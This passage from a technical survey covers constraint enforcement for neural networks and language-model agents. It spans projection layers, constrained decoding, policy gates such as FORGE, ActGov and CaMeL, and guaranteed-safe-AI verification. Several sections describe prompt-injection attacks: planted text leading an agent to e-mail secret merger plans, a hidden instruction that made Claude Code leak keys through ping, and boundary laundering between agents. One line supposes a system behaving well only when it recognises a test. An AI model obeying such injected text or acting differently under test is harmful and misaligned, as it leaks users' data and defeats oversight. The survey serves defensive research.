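Methods that require convex constraints cannot directly enforce obstacle avoidance, one of the most important safety limits. The space around an obstacle is not convex, because a straight line between two free points can run through the obstacle. Grontas and colleagues plan paths for fleets of vehicles but leave collisions between vehicles to future work. Control barrier functions can sometimes get around this problem by turning obstacle avoidance into an affine limit on the next command, which is how HardNet could steer past obstacles.

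Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle nonlinear limits directly in *HardNet++*. Their layer replaces each curved limit with a straight-line approximation at the current point, takes a cautious step towards satisfying it, and repeats. They prove that the total violation shrinks exponentially, provided the limits are smooth enough and the violation always has a downhill slope. The second condition can fail at the exact centre of an elliptical obstacle. The straight-line approximation is flat there, so an obstacle constraint on its own would produce a step of zero and leave the point where it is.

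One test of the method used a simulated robot that had to plan ten steps past an elliptical obstacle, from 100 starting positions. After 500 rounds of correction, the method's plans were on average 1.4% worse than a conventional solver's, and 18% worse in the worst case. Some plans still violated the constraints. The obstacle constraint required a value of at least 1, and the largest shortfall was 0.006. Planned positions or headings also deviated from the robot's equations of motion by up to 0.058. A designer can allow for small violations by requiring 1.01 instead of 1, but choosing that margin takes a reliable estimate of the worst violation, which 100 trials do not provide.

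| Method | Limits it accepts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Affine, independent, no more than the outputs | Exact satisfaction, from one formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of affine limits | Exact satisfaction, at a cost that can grow exponentially |
| Πnet | Convex sets | Equalities exactly, inequalities to a tolerance |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear limits | Satisfaction to a tolerance, if regularity conditions hold |

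Like control barrier functions, all of these methods need at least one permitted output for every input. For example, if the power supply fails while the motors must still deliver 1 kilowatt, no output satisfies both constraints, so projection cannot find one.

Projection can also make training harder. The raw outputs (3, 2) and (4, 3) both become (2.5, 1.5), so the training signal is the same for a slightly excessive request as for a very excessive one. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) calls this gradient saturation. The paper's alternative shrinks every raw output towards a fixed point inside the permitted set, so that different raw outputs always give different results. However, the network can then approach the boundary but never reach it, and the best decision often lies on the boundary, as when both motors should share the full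 4 kilowatts.

Even an exact projection guarantees only that the network's outputs satisfy the specified constraint. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses a HardNet layer in software that estimates a machine's state from its sensors. The layer enforces a stability condition exactly, but the condition refers to a learned model of the machine, so the paper needs a separate argument about how far the real machine may differ from the model.

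### Constrained decoding

There is no simple formula for finding the "nearest permitted text" to a language model's output, so engineers use a different method, which relies on how these models generate text. A language model produces text in tokens, pieces that are often about the length of a short word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called the decoder picks one.

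In constrained decoding, a designer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which complete outputs are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the basic procedure. Before the decoder chooses each token, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. The decoder masks the others by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the rest to add up to 1. It therefore cannot choose an invalid token, even one to which the model assigned a high probability.

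The grammar often comes from a schema, which describes the fields a record must have and the values each may take. A payment order might need a recipient from the approved list and a whole number of pounds from 1 to 500. If the model has written "52" as the amount, the decoder masks every further digit, because 520 to 529 are all above the limit. Many companies now use this method to make language models produce data that other software can read, and OpenAI and several open-source projects offer it ready-made.

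The daily cap from the payments example is harder to write into a grammar, because it depends on how much the recipient has already received that day. A program could generate a new grammar for each order, with a maximum of £80 for a plumber who has received £420. A grammar cannot enforce revocation, because the user may revoke access after the model has written the order and before the bank carries it out.

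The guarantee also applies only to outputs that the model finishes. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The share probably stayed below 100% because some outputs reached their length limit before the closing bracket. Software that receives the output still has to check that it is complete.

A grammar is not enough to constrain generated code, because whether a line is valid often depends on earlier lines, for instance on whether they declare a variable as a number or as text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) describes a checker that decides after each piece of code whether any continuation would respect these types. Where the program needs a number, for example, the decoder must still allow a text variable called `name`, because the model may continue to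 `name.length`, which is a number.

"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" applies type constraints during decoding to writing, translating and repairing TypeScript code. The constraints more than halved compilation errors across a range of models and consistently increased the share of programs that worked correctly. Some compilation errors remained, so a compiler still has to check the result. A program that compiles can also do the wrong thing, and ruling that out requires a formal statement of what the program should do.

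### How masking distorts the model's choice

Masking ensures that a valid output is still possible after each token, but it does not account for how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose a payments assistant is allowed to pay only Anna or Bob. The model starts the recipient's name with "A" 90% of the time and with "B" 10% of the time. After "A", it completes the name as "Anna" only 1% of the time and otherwise writes "Acme", a company it is not allowed to pay. After "B", it always writes "Bob".

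The decoder allows "A", because "Anna" is a valid name, and then masks the letters that would lead to "Acme". The order therefore names Anna 90% of the time. The model by itself would have written "Anna" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Bob" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the decoder kept these proportions and dropped only the invalid outputs, Anna's share would be

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%.

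Masking has made a model usually choose a recipient that it otherwise almost never names. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder committing to an opening even when most of the likely continuations are errors. In another example, from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar accepts any string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

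In the payments example, the decoder replaced a forbidden payment with a permitted one to someone else, which is a worse safety problem than the wrong proportions. The model put most of its probability on paying Acme, and the right response was probably to pay nobody. A gate would have refused the order. Adding a "no payment" option to the grammar helps only partly, because the decoder can no longer choose it after picking "A". For irreversible actions, it seems safer to let the model name any recipient and then refuse the order if the name is not on the list.

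Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, which aims to sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. This would give Anna 8%. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the requirement as keeping the relative probability of any two valid outputs the same as in the unconstrained model. The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely and try again whenever the result is invalid. This would take about nine attempts on average in the payments example, but the model might never produce a valid long document.

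Computing the target directly is also impractical, because the decoder would need to know the total probability of all valid continuations after every token. Park and colleagues approximate it by sampling repeatedly. Each sample reveals some of the probability that leads to invalid outputs, and the algorithm gives less weight to the openings that lead to them. After enough samples, "A" would lose most of its weight. The first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, though, so the correction takes extra computing time. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with rewards for complete outputs. This resembles training a network with its projection layer attached.

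Masking can also force the model to divide valid text into tokens in an unfamiliar way. A single token may span several grammar symbols, such as a closing quotation mark and a comma, but a decoder that allows only one symbol at a time makes the model write them as separate tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can lower accuracy significantly, and presents a decoder that avoids them with little or no loss of speed.

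### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that language models became less accurate when they had to answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed the decoder and worked on correcting the distortion it introduced. In *CRANE* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues proved a limit on models whose grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room to write out reasoning steps before the answer. Such models can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can solve regardless of input length.

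Lee and colleagues tested whether masking was the cause. Two of them, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, had also worked on grammar-aligned decoding. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, along with writing tasks, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran the structured versions with and without masking to separate the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. The table gives average accuracy on the three reasoning tests for five of the models.

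| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| olmo3-7b | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

Most of the loss came from asking for a format. Across the six models with public weights, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it before any masking. This is good evidence that a perfect decoder would recover only a small part of the loss on average, though not for every model. Enforcement nearly doubled the loss for olmo3-7b.

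Letting the model reason first recovered most of the lost accuracy. In one version, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, which significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened 2. In the other, the model wrote hidden reasoning before its structured answer, which improved 43 and worsened 11. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly finds, on mathematical problems, that the harm comes from making a model write structured output before it has finished reasoning, and that models with capacity to spare lose nothing. It also warns that forcing a model to call a software function with no reasoning phase can be catastrophic, which is relevant to any assistant that goes straight from a request to a payment order.

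These results do not show that every constraint is harmful. Lee and colleagues studied rules about presentation and caution against applying their findings to rules that encode correctness. Type constraints helped models write working code, and Lee and colleagues cite a study in which masking made models better at translating sentences into logic. The open-weight models they tested were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the newer commercial models lost little or nothing when merely asked for a format. Still, the evidence fairly clearly favors letting the model reason in free text that triggers no action and constraining only the final order.

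### Valid form and correct content

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write prescriptions, and its schema requires a drug from an approved list, a dose between 1 and 50 milligrams and a number of doses per day. If a patient needs 5 milligrams, an order for 50 still satisfies the schema. The hospital could narrow the range using the patient's age and weight, but the order could still be for the wrong patient. A projection layer has the same weakness. It always keeps the two motors within their combined limit of 4 kilowatts, but an output of (2.5, 1.5) is no use if the first motor needs 3 kilowatts to lift its load.

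In the format tests, masking raised the share of valid outputs by more than 36 percentage points, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. The extreme case was gpt-5.4-nano, whose accuracy in mathematics fell 59 points when the decoder enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a remark that it would now solve the problem, instead of the solution. Because the XML was valid, software that checked only the format would have accepted these outputs.

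Zhao and colleagues likewise caution that their guarantee covers only the specified limits. Enforcing the format can even remove a useful warning. When an unconstrained model makes a mistake, it sometimes produces a malformed order, which the pharmacy's software rejects automatically. With a mask, the order is well formed despite the mistake, and the software can catch a wrong dose only by comparing it with the patient's records, which the grammar does not contain.

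## Checking a language-model agent's actions with fixed rules

A program between the language model and the bank can check each payment order against records that a grammar does not contain, such as the day's earlier payments and the user's current permissions.

Fixed rules can check a language-model agent's actions because the agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as read a file, send an e-mail or make a payment. The model only writes text, and nothing happens in the outside world until other software finds a tool call in that text and runs it. A check at that point can stop any action that passes through it. Tool calls are also easy to check because, however the user words a request for a payment, the resulting call always consists of a tool name and a few arguments, such as an account number and an amount, which ordinary code can read exactly.

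*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security outside it. Attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that train a model to resist them, first with image classifiers and now with language models. A prompt that manipulates the model does not change the rules enforced by code outside it.

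*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared a written instruction with a gate that checks the agent's actions against fixed rules. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, had to summarise a document and e-mail the summary. Text planted in the document described sending top-secret merger plans to an outside address as part of a compulsory audit. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak data, it sent the plans in all five trials. With the gate, it never sent them in five trials under each of three sets of rules, and it still completed every harmless version of the task. Five trials with one small, older model are weak evidence of how often prompts fail in general, but the gate's success did not depend on the model recognising the trick.

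### How a gate reaches a decision

A gate is a function that takes a tool name, the arguments and the recorded state, and returns a verdict. The recorded state is whatever the gate has stored that its rules need, such as the day's payments and whether the user has revoked access. For the payments cap, let *L* be the daily limit for one recipient, *S* the total already sent to that recipient today and *x* the proposed amount. The gate allows the call exactly when

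*S* + *x* ≤ *L*.

If the limit is £500 and the agent has already sent £300, the gate blocks a call for £250 because it would bring the total to £550. It allows a call for £200, which would bring the total to exactly £500.

The arithmetic is simple, but keeping *S* correct takes care. Suppose the agent makes two calls for £150 at the same moment. If the gate checks both before it records either, each check gives £450, both calls pass, and the recipient gets a total of £600. The gate therefore has to decide one call at a time, or reserve the money as it approves each call. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that the guarantee of Bounded Agents, a system that tracks history and budgets, relies on the assumption that calls are decided one at a time.

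Retries and delays cause similar trouble. If the bank's reply gets lost, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the safe choice is for the gate to count it as made. For a queued payment, the gate has to check for revocation both when the agent requests the payment and when it is sent.

### What a rule can refer to

The biggest difference between policy systems is how much their rules can take into account.

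| A rule can refer to | Example | System |
|---|---|---|
| A single call | No single payment exceeds £500 | Progent |
| Events and earlier calls | No recipient gets more than £500 in a day | AgentSpec |
| The origin of data | No payment goes to an account number found in an e-mail | FORGE |
| Several agents | One agent's approval does not cover another agent's payment | FORGE |

Progent's rules restrict which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. Such rules are simple to write and check, but they can miss harm that depends on where an argument came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent that required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the address that `ping`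 looked up, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server. A rule against `ping` would have stopped this attack, but a list of command names does not express the general rule that secret data must not reach an outside address.

According to Zhou and Zhang, events trigger AgentSpec's rules. When the agent proposes a transfer, for instance, the system runs the check attached to transfers. They point out that what such a rule can express depends on which facts the system observes. In their comparison, Palumbo and colleagues describe AgentSpec's rule language as expressive and its enforcement as deterministic, but say its rules cannot follow a chain of influence through several events or from one agent to another.

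FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, can follow such chains. It keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a point, and an arrow runs from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Policy authors write rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule against leaks needs three definitions:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
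- An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries secrets.
- The gate denies any action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries secrets.

The first two definitions are recursive, so they follow influence through any number of steps. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, then an internal file, and then tries to e-mail an outsider. The e-mail depends on both, so the gate blocks it. The same e-mail would pass if the agent had read only the vendor's document. Datalog finishes with a single answer on any finite set of facts, which matters because every action must wait for the check.

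The graph records what may have influenced an event, because nobody can tell which parts of the context a language model used. FORGE treats each message the model writes as dependent on everything the model had been shown, so labels spread widely and the gate can block harmless actions.

History rules can be demanding. In one case study, FORGE stopped a programming agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Checking only that a scan had run would not have been enough, because the agent could have changed the code afterwards.

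To test several agents working together, Palumbo and colleagues used MALADE, in which specialised agents consult US drug labels to judge whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval for its own session. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses without the gate and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way. The gate increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, because agents usually asked for approval only after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues believe that FORGE is the first framework to check rules across agents while they run. That claim may be too strong, since Zhou and Zhang describe SEAgent, which matches patterns in graphs of interactions between agents.

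### FORGE on attacks and customer service

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and a simple prompt defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the prompt defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each argument came from, reduced this to 0.9%.

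That 0.9% includes attacks that the benchmark counts as successful because the agent attempted the forbidden calls, even though the gate blocked them. Without these, the figure is 0.2%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written reply to the user, which the gate did not check. The gate also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

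On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the gate raised agents' success rate, averaged over three models, from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gate's typical decision took under a millisecond.

The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because their rules forbid different kinds of action. An airline agent that cancels a non-cancellable ticket fails its task, so a rule that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance to succeed. In AgentDojo, many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information, which the security rules restrict.

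Giving the agent a second chance requires telling it why the gate refused, and designers disagree about whether to do this. FORGE returns an explanation. The system in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) ends the request without giving the planning model any feedback, so that a manipulated planner cannot keep revising its plan until it passes. This danger seems small for the payments cap, because rewording a plan doesn't change the total. It is greater for a rule with gaps that a planner could find through repeated attempts.

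### ActGov and rules over a fixed set of facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes rules easier to verify by limiting what the rules can refer to. It converts each proposed tool call and its context into a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. Separate records might show whether the task permits the tool, whether an argument came from a trusted source, and whether the user still has to approve something.

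The policy has three layers. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, task permissions allow the payment tool but not the tool that changes the password. Hard invariants, such as a ban on sending anything out because of injected text, apply to every task. Procedural obligations cover unclear cases. For example, they might require the user to confirm the account number if the system cannot tell whether it came from the user.

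Because the records have finitely many possible values, a solver called Z3 can search every combination before deployment for one where the policy gives a verdict that a stated safety requirement forbids. If Z3 finds one, the designers revise the policy. Otherwise, they freeze the policy, and the running system only has to evaluate it.

The proof covers the rules but not the records. Some records come directly from the system's data, but a language model fills in others, including where an argument came from. If an attacker gets that model to mark an account number as the user's own, a correct policy may still allow the payment. The model's task in ActGov is much narrower than deciding whether to pay, but the model remains part of the trusted base.

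Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties, at most two of 280 attacks (0.7%) succeeded. Without any defence, only 3.6% to 11.1% succeeded. When there were no attacks, adding ActGov reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.7% to 60.0% with DeepSeek-v4-pro but left it at 66.7% with Qwen3.6-flash.

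These results depend on policies fitted to each benchmark. GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds, using half of the attack scenarios, and people reviewed them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policies to AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn policies to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded in either case. Zhang and colleagues call this absolute safety, but a gate that blocked nearly every action would produce the same result. An organisation adopting ActGov would probably have to build new policies for its own tools and tasks.

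### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The gates described so far check calls from a model that has already read the attacker's text. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison and adds information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses those labels to restrict where the data may go.

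*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information such as a client's name from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and keeps two labels on every value, one for its source and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

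An instruction hidden in an e-mail cannot add a step to the program, because the planner never sees the e-mail. It can still change a value that the program uses. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a three-step plan:

1. Read the messages in a channel.
2. Have the second model extract Bob's e-mail address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If an attacker has posted their own address as Bob's, the plan runs exactly as written and sends the attacker the message meant for Bob. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would miss this, because the post contains a false address but no instructions.

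CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, catches this by labeling each value with a level of trust. Text that the planner wrote into the program is trusted, tool outputs are untrusted, and anything the second model extracts has the lowest trust. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them. The meeting text is therefore trusted but the address is not, so a rule that recipients must be trusted blocks the call.

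The same problem can arise later from data stored in an agent's memory. Girrens and Wang give an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. SPA stores the number with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the stored data. When the new plan uses the number in a payment, the number still has its label, and SPA rejects the plan.

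SPA reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version in which tasks span several requests. A label records where an account number came from, but not whether the number is genuine. Real invoices also come from outside, so a strict rule rejects their account numbers too. Completed tasks on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when Girrens and Wang switched the labels on. A practical payments assistant would need some way to raise a value's trust level, such as asking the user to confirm the account number.

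### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it. If the tenth call breaks a rule, the first nine have already run, and someone may have to undo them. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs, and keeps CaMeL's checks for whatever it cannot determine in advance.

CaMeLoT first turns the program into a finite-state machine, a list of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them. The plan to message Bob has five states: the start, one for each of the three calls, and the end. CaMeLoT labels the states with facts, such as which tool the program is calling and whether its arguments are trusted. A model checker, software that examines every possible path through the machine, then tests each rule. The rule for this plan is that, on every path, the recipient is trusted whenever the program sends a direct message.

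The address becomes untrusted at the second call, and the third call uses it as the recipient. The model checker therefore reports a violation and returns the path that leads to it, called a counterexample. CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into plain-language feedback and sends it to the planner to repair the program. It repeats the check until the program passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit. A repaired plan might use an address the user typed in the original request.

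The state machine is a simplified version of the program in which both branches of every condition are possible and a loop may run any number of times. The check can therefore reject safe plans, but it does not miss a violation just because a loop usually ends early.

Because the model checker has the complete plan, it can also test some liveness properties, which a gate cannot enforce by refusing calls. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A rule for a payments assistant could require every path with a payment to include a request for the bank's confirmation. Passing this check shows only that the plan contains the request, not that the bank will answer it.

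Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for the security team and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but is not a fair comparison. It is more informative that CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. Checking the plan can therefore reduce late refusals, but the gate is still needed.

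### Agents that give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work to one another, even if they all use CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the applicant data, which contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinator had this data summarised and put the summary into its request to a notification agent.

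The planted instruction never reached the database agent's planner or the coordinator's planner. But the notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner handled the coordinator's whole request as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

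The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. One is a written instruction, which the receiving planner can read. The other is data, passed as named variables that the planner's program can use but the planner cannot read. The interpreter blocks any request whose written instruction depends on a tool's output. It also passes along the data's labels so that the receiving agent can apply the same policies.

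Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Without protection, results for individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of attacks, while GPT-5.5 fell for none. The difference between the last two rows comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of which succeeded by boundary laundering. Such a small difference is weak evidence that multi-CaMeL is better than separate CaMeL agents. The notification agent's behaviour is better evidence, as is the fact that multi-CaMeL closes the route all these attacks used.

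On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning before seeing any data, and better planners reduce it.

Planning first also requires knowing the format of every tool's output in advance. A CaMeL planner has to write the code that extracts a date, for example, before any result exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and find the date. Neither benchmark's tool descriptions gave output formats, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added them for every tool. They regard this as a modest, one-off job, which seems right for a company's own databases. It would be harder for an agent that relies on tools whose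 developers change the output format without notice.

Even with known formats, plans can go wrong when the data is not what the planner expected. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The coordinator's program, written before this happened, used the substitute data as if it were correct.

The security results cover only attempts to change which actions the agents take. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every test with CaMeL's security policies switched off, so nothing would have stopped a false address for Bob from reaching a send call. They also acknowledge a flaw in the interpreter's labels. For example, a program might set a variable to "routine" and change it to "urgent" only if an e-mail contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value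 depended on the e-mail. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so untrusted data might still influence a written instruction.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate is software, so it can crash, time out or lose access to the records it needs. A fail-closed gate then blocks the call, and a fail-open gate lets it through. If the payments gate cannot read today's total, a fail-closed version refuses the £250 payment even if the recipient has received nothing today, while a fail-open version pays it even if £300 has already been sent.

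SPA is explicitly fail-closed. If any stage of preparing or checking a plan fails, it ends the request instead of running a partly checked plan. A fail-open design keeps a service running during a fault, but gives attackers a reason to cause one. Failing closed is clearly better for payments because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

A gate can also allow a forbidden action without any visible error. In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, and if no rule applies, the system uses a default set by whoever deploys it. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the system loses the record that a file is confidential, the rule against leaking secrets no longer applies, and a default of "allow" lets the e-mail go out. But if a rule denies a protected call unless the system holds a record of approval, losing that record blocks the call. It is therefore safer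 to require a record for permission than for denial. FORGE also guards against late records by waiting to decide until the policy engine has received the full history behind an action.

Blocking an action is a simpler fallback for an agent than for a moving vehicle, because blocking a payment, for example, usually leaves things as they were. This isn't true when the agent has half finished a task. If an agent cancels a traveller's flight and the gate then blocks the replacement booking, the traveller has no flight. Checking the whole plan first makes this less likely, but a gate that uses live records can still block the second step after the first has gone through.

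## Proving that a system's effects on the world stay acceptable

A gate can leave a traveller without a flight because its rules describe tool calls, not what happens to the traveller. Ruling out bad outcomes requires predicting what each action will lead to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model of the AI system's environment, a safety specification for the system's effects, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

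For the car, the world model would cover the brakes, the road and the obstacle. The specification might require a collision risk below one in a million per trip, and the verifier would have to show that the network's driving meets that limit. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand the network, as with an override. The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want such guarantees for AI systems that are at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants.

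### Why supporters think testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing finds real faults but argue that finding none proves little. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. Even a long safe record may stop being relevant. A million safe miles are weak evidence that a self-driving car will stay safe if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

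These problems get worse as systems become more capable. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. Widespread use of AI also changes the conditions in which it operates, so the test conditions go out of date. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that users can build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any test set can sample.

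A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those that no tester thought of, but not situations missing from the model.

### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
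| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
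| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
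| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for a person to check |

The levels cannot be compared across columns. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, whereas a world model at level 5 is unattainable for most physical tasks. Unlike a statement about a program's arithmetic, which can hold in every possible world, "the car stops in time" is false in any world where the brakes fail.

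Engineers can write a world model by hand for something like an aircraft controller, but for an economy or an ecosystem they would probably have to learn much of it from data. People are especially hard to model, because a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a very advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should instead list everything a person might do, and that the proof should cover every case. For example, a car's world model might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, without predicting the direction or speed.

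A specification can also compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. One of Dalrymple's examples requires that

P(someone is harmed who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The comparison avoids blaming the AI for harm it did not cause. However, the choice of baseline matters. If the car is already heading for the obstacle, doing nothing also ends in a crash, so this rule would not count the crash against the AI. (Whether people can write down what they want at all is a separate dispute.)

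The verifier's proof often takes the form of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind, the barrier certificate, is a function *B* of the system's state that meets three conditions for some threshold *δ*:

- *B* is at most *δ* in every starting state.
- *B* is above *δ* in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is at most *δ* now, it is still at most *δ* one step later.

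Induction can prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a tank loses a tenth of its water every hour, and an AI controls a valve that can add up to 1 cubic metre per hour. The tank starts with at most 5 cubic metres and overflows above 12. If it holds at most 10 cubic metres, an hour later it holds at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Since it starts below 10, it never exceeds 10 and so never overflows, whatever the AI does with the valve.

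### How a policy would be accepted or refused

Dalrymple calls the system that makes this decision a gatekeeper. It considers a policy, which here means the AI's rule for choosing actions and not the set of rules that a gate enforces. The gatekeeper accepts a policy only if, for every set of conditions *C* that the world model allows,

P(unsafe outcome, given *C*) ≤ *p*,

where *p* is the agreed limit. This is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a car's chance of crashing on a trip is 0.01% on dry roads and 5% on ice, and 1% of trips are on ice. The average is about 0.06%, which would pass a limit of 0.1%. The gatekeeper would refuse the policy because of the 5% on ice.

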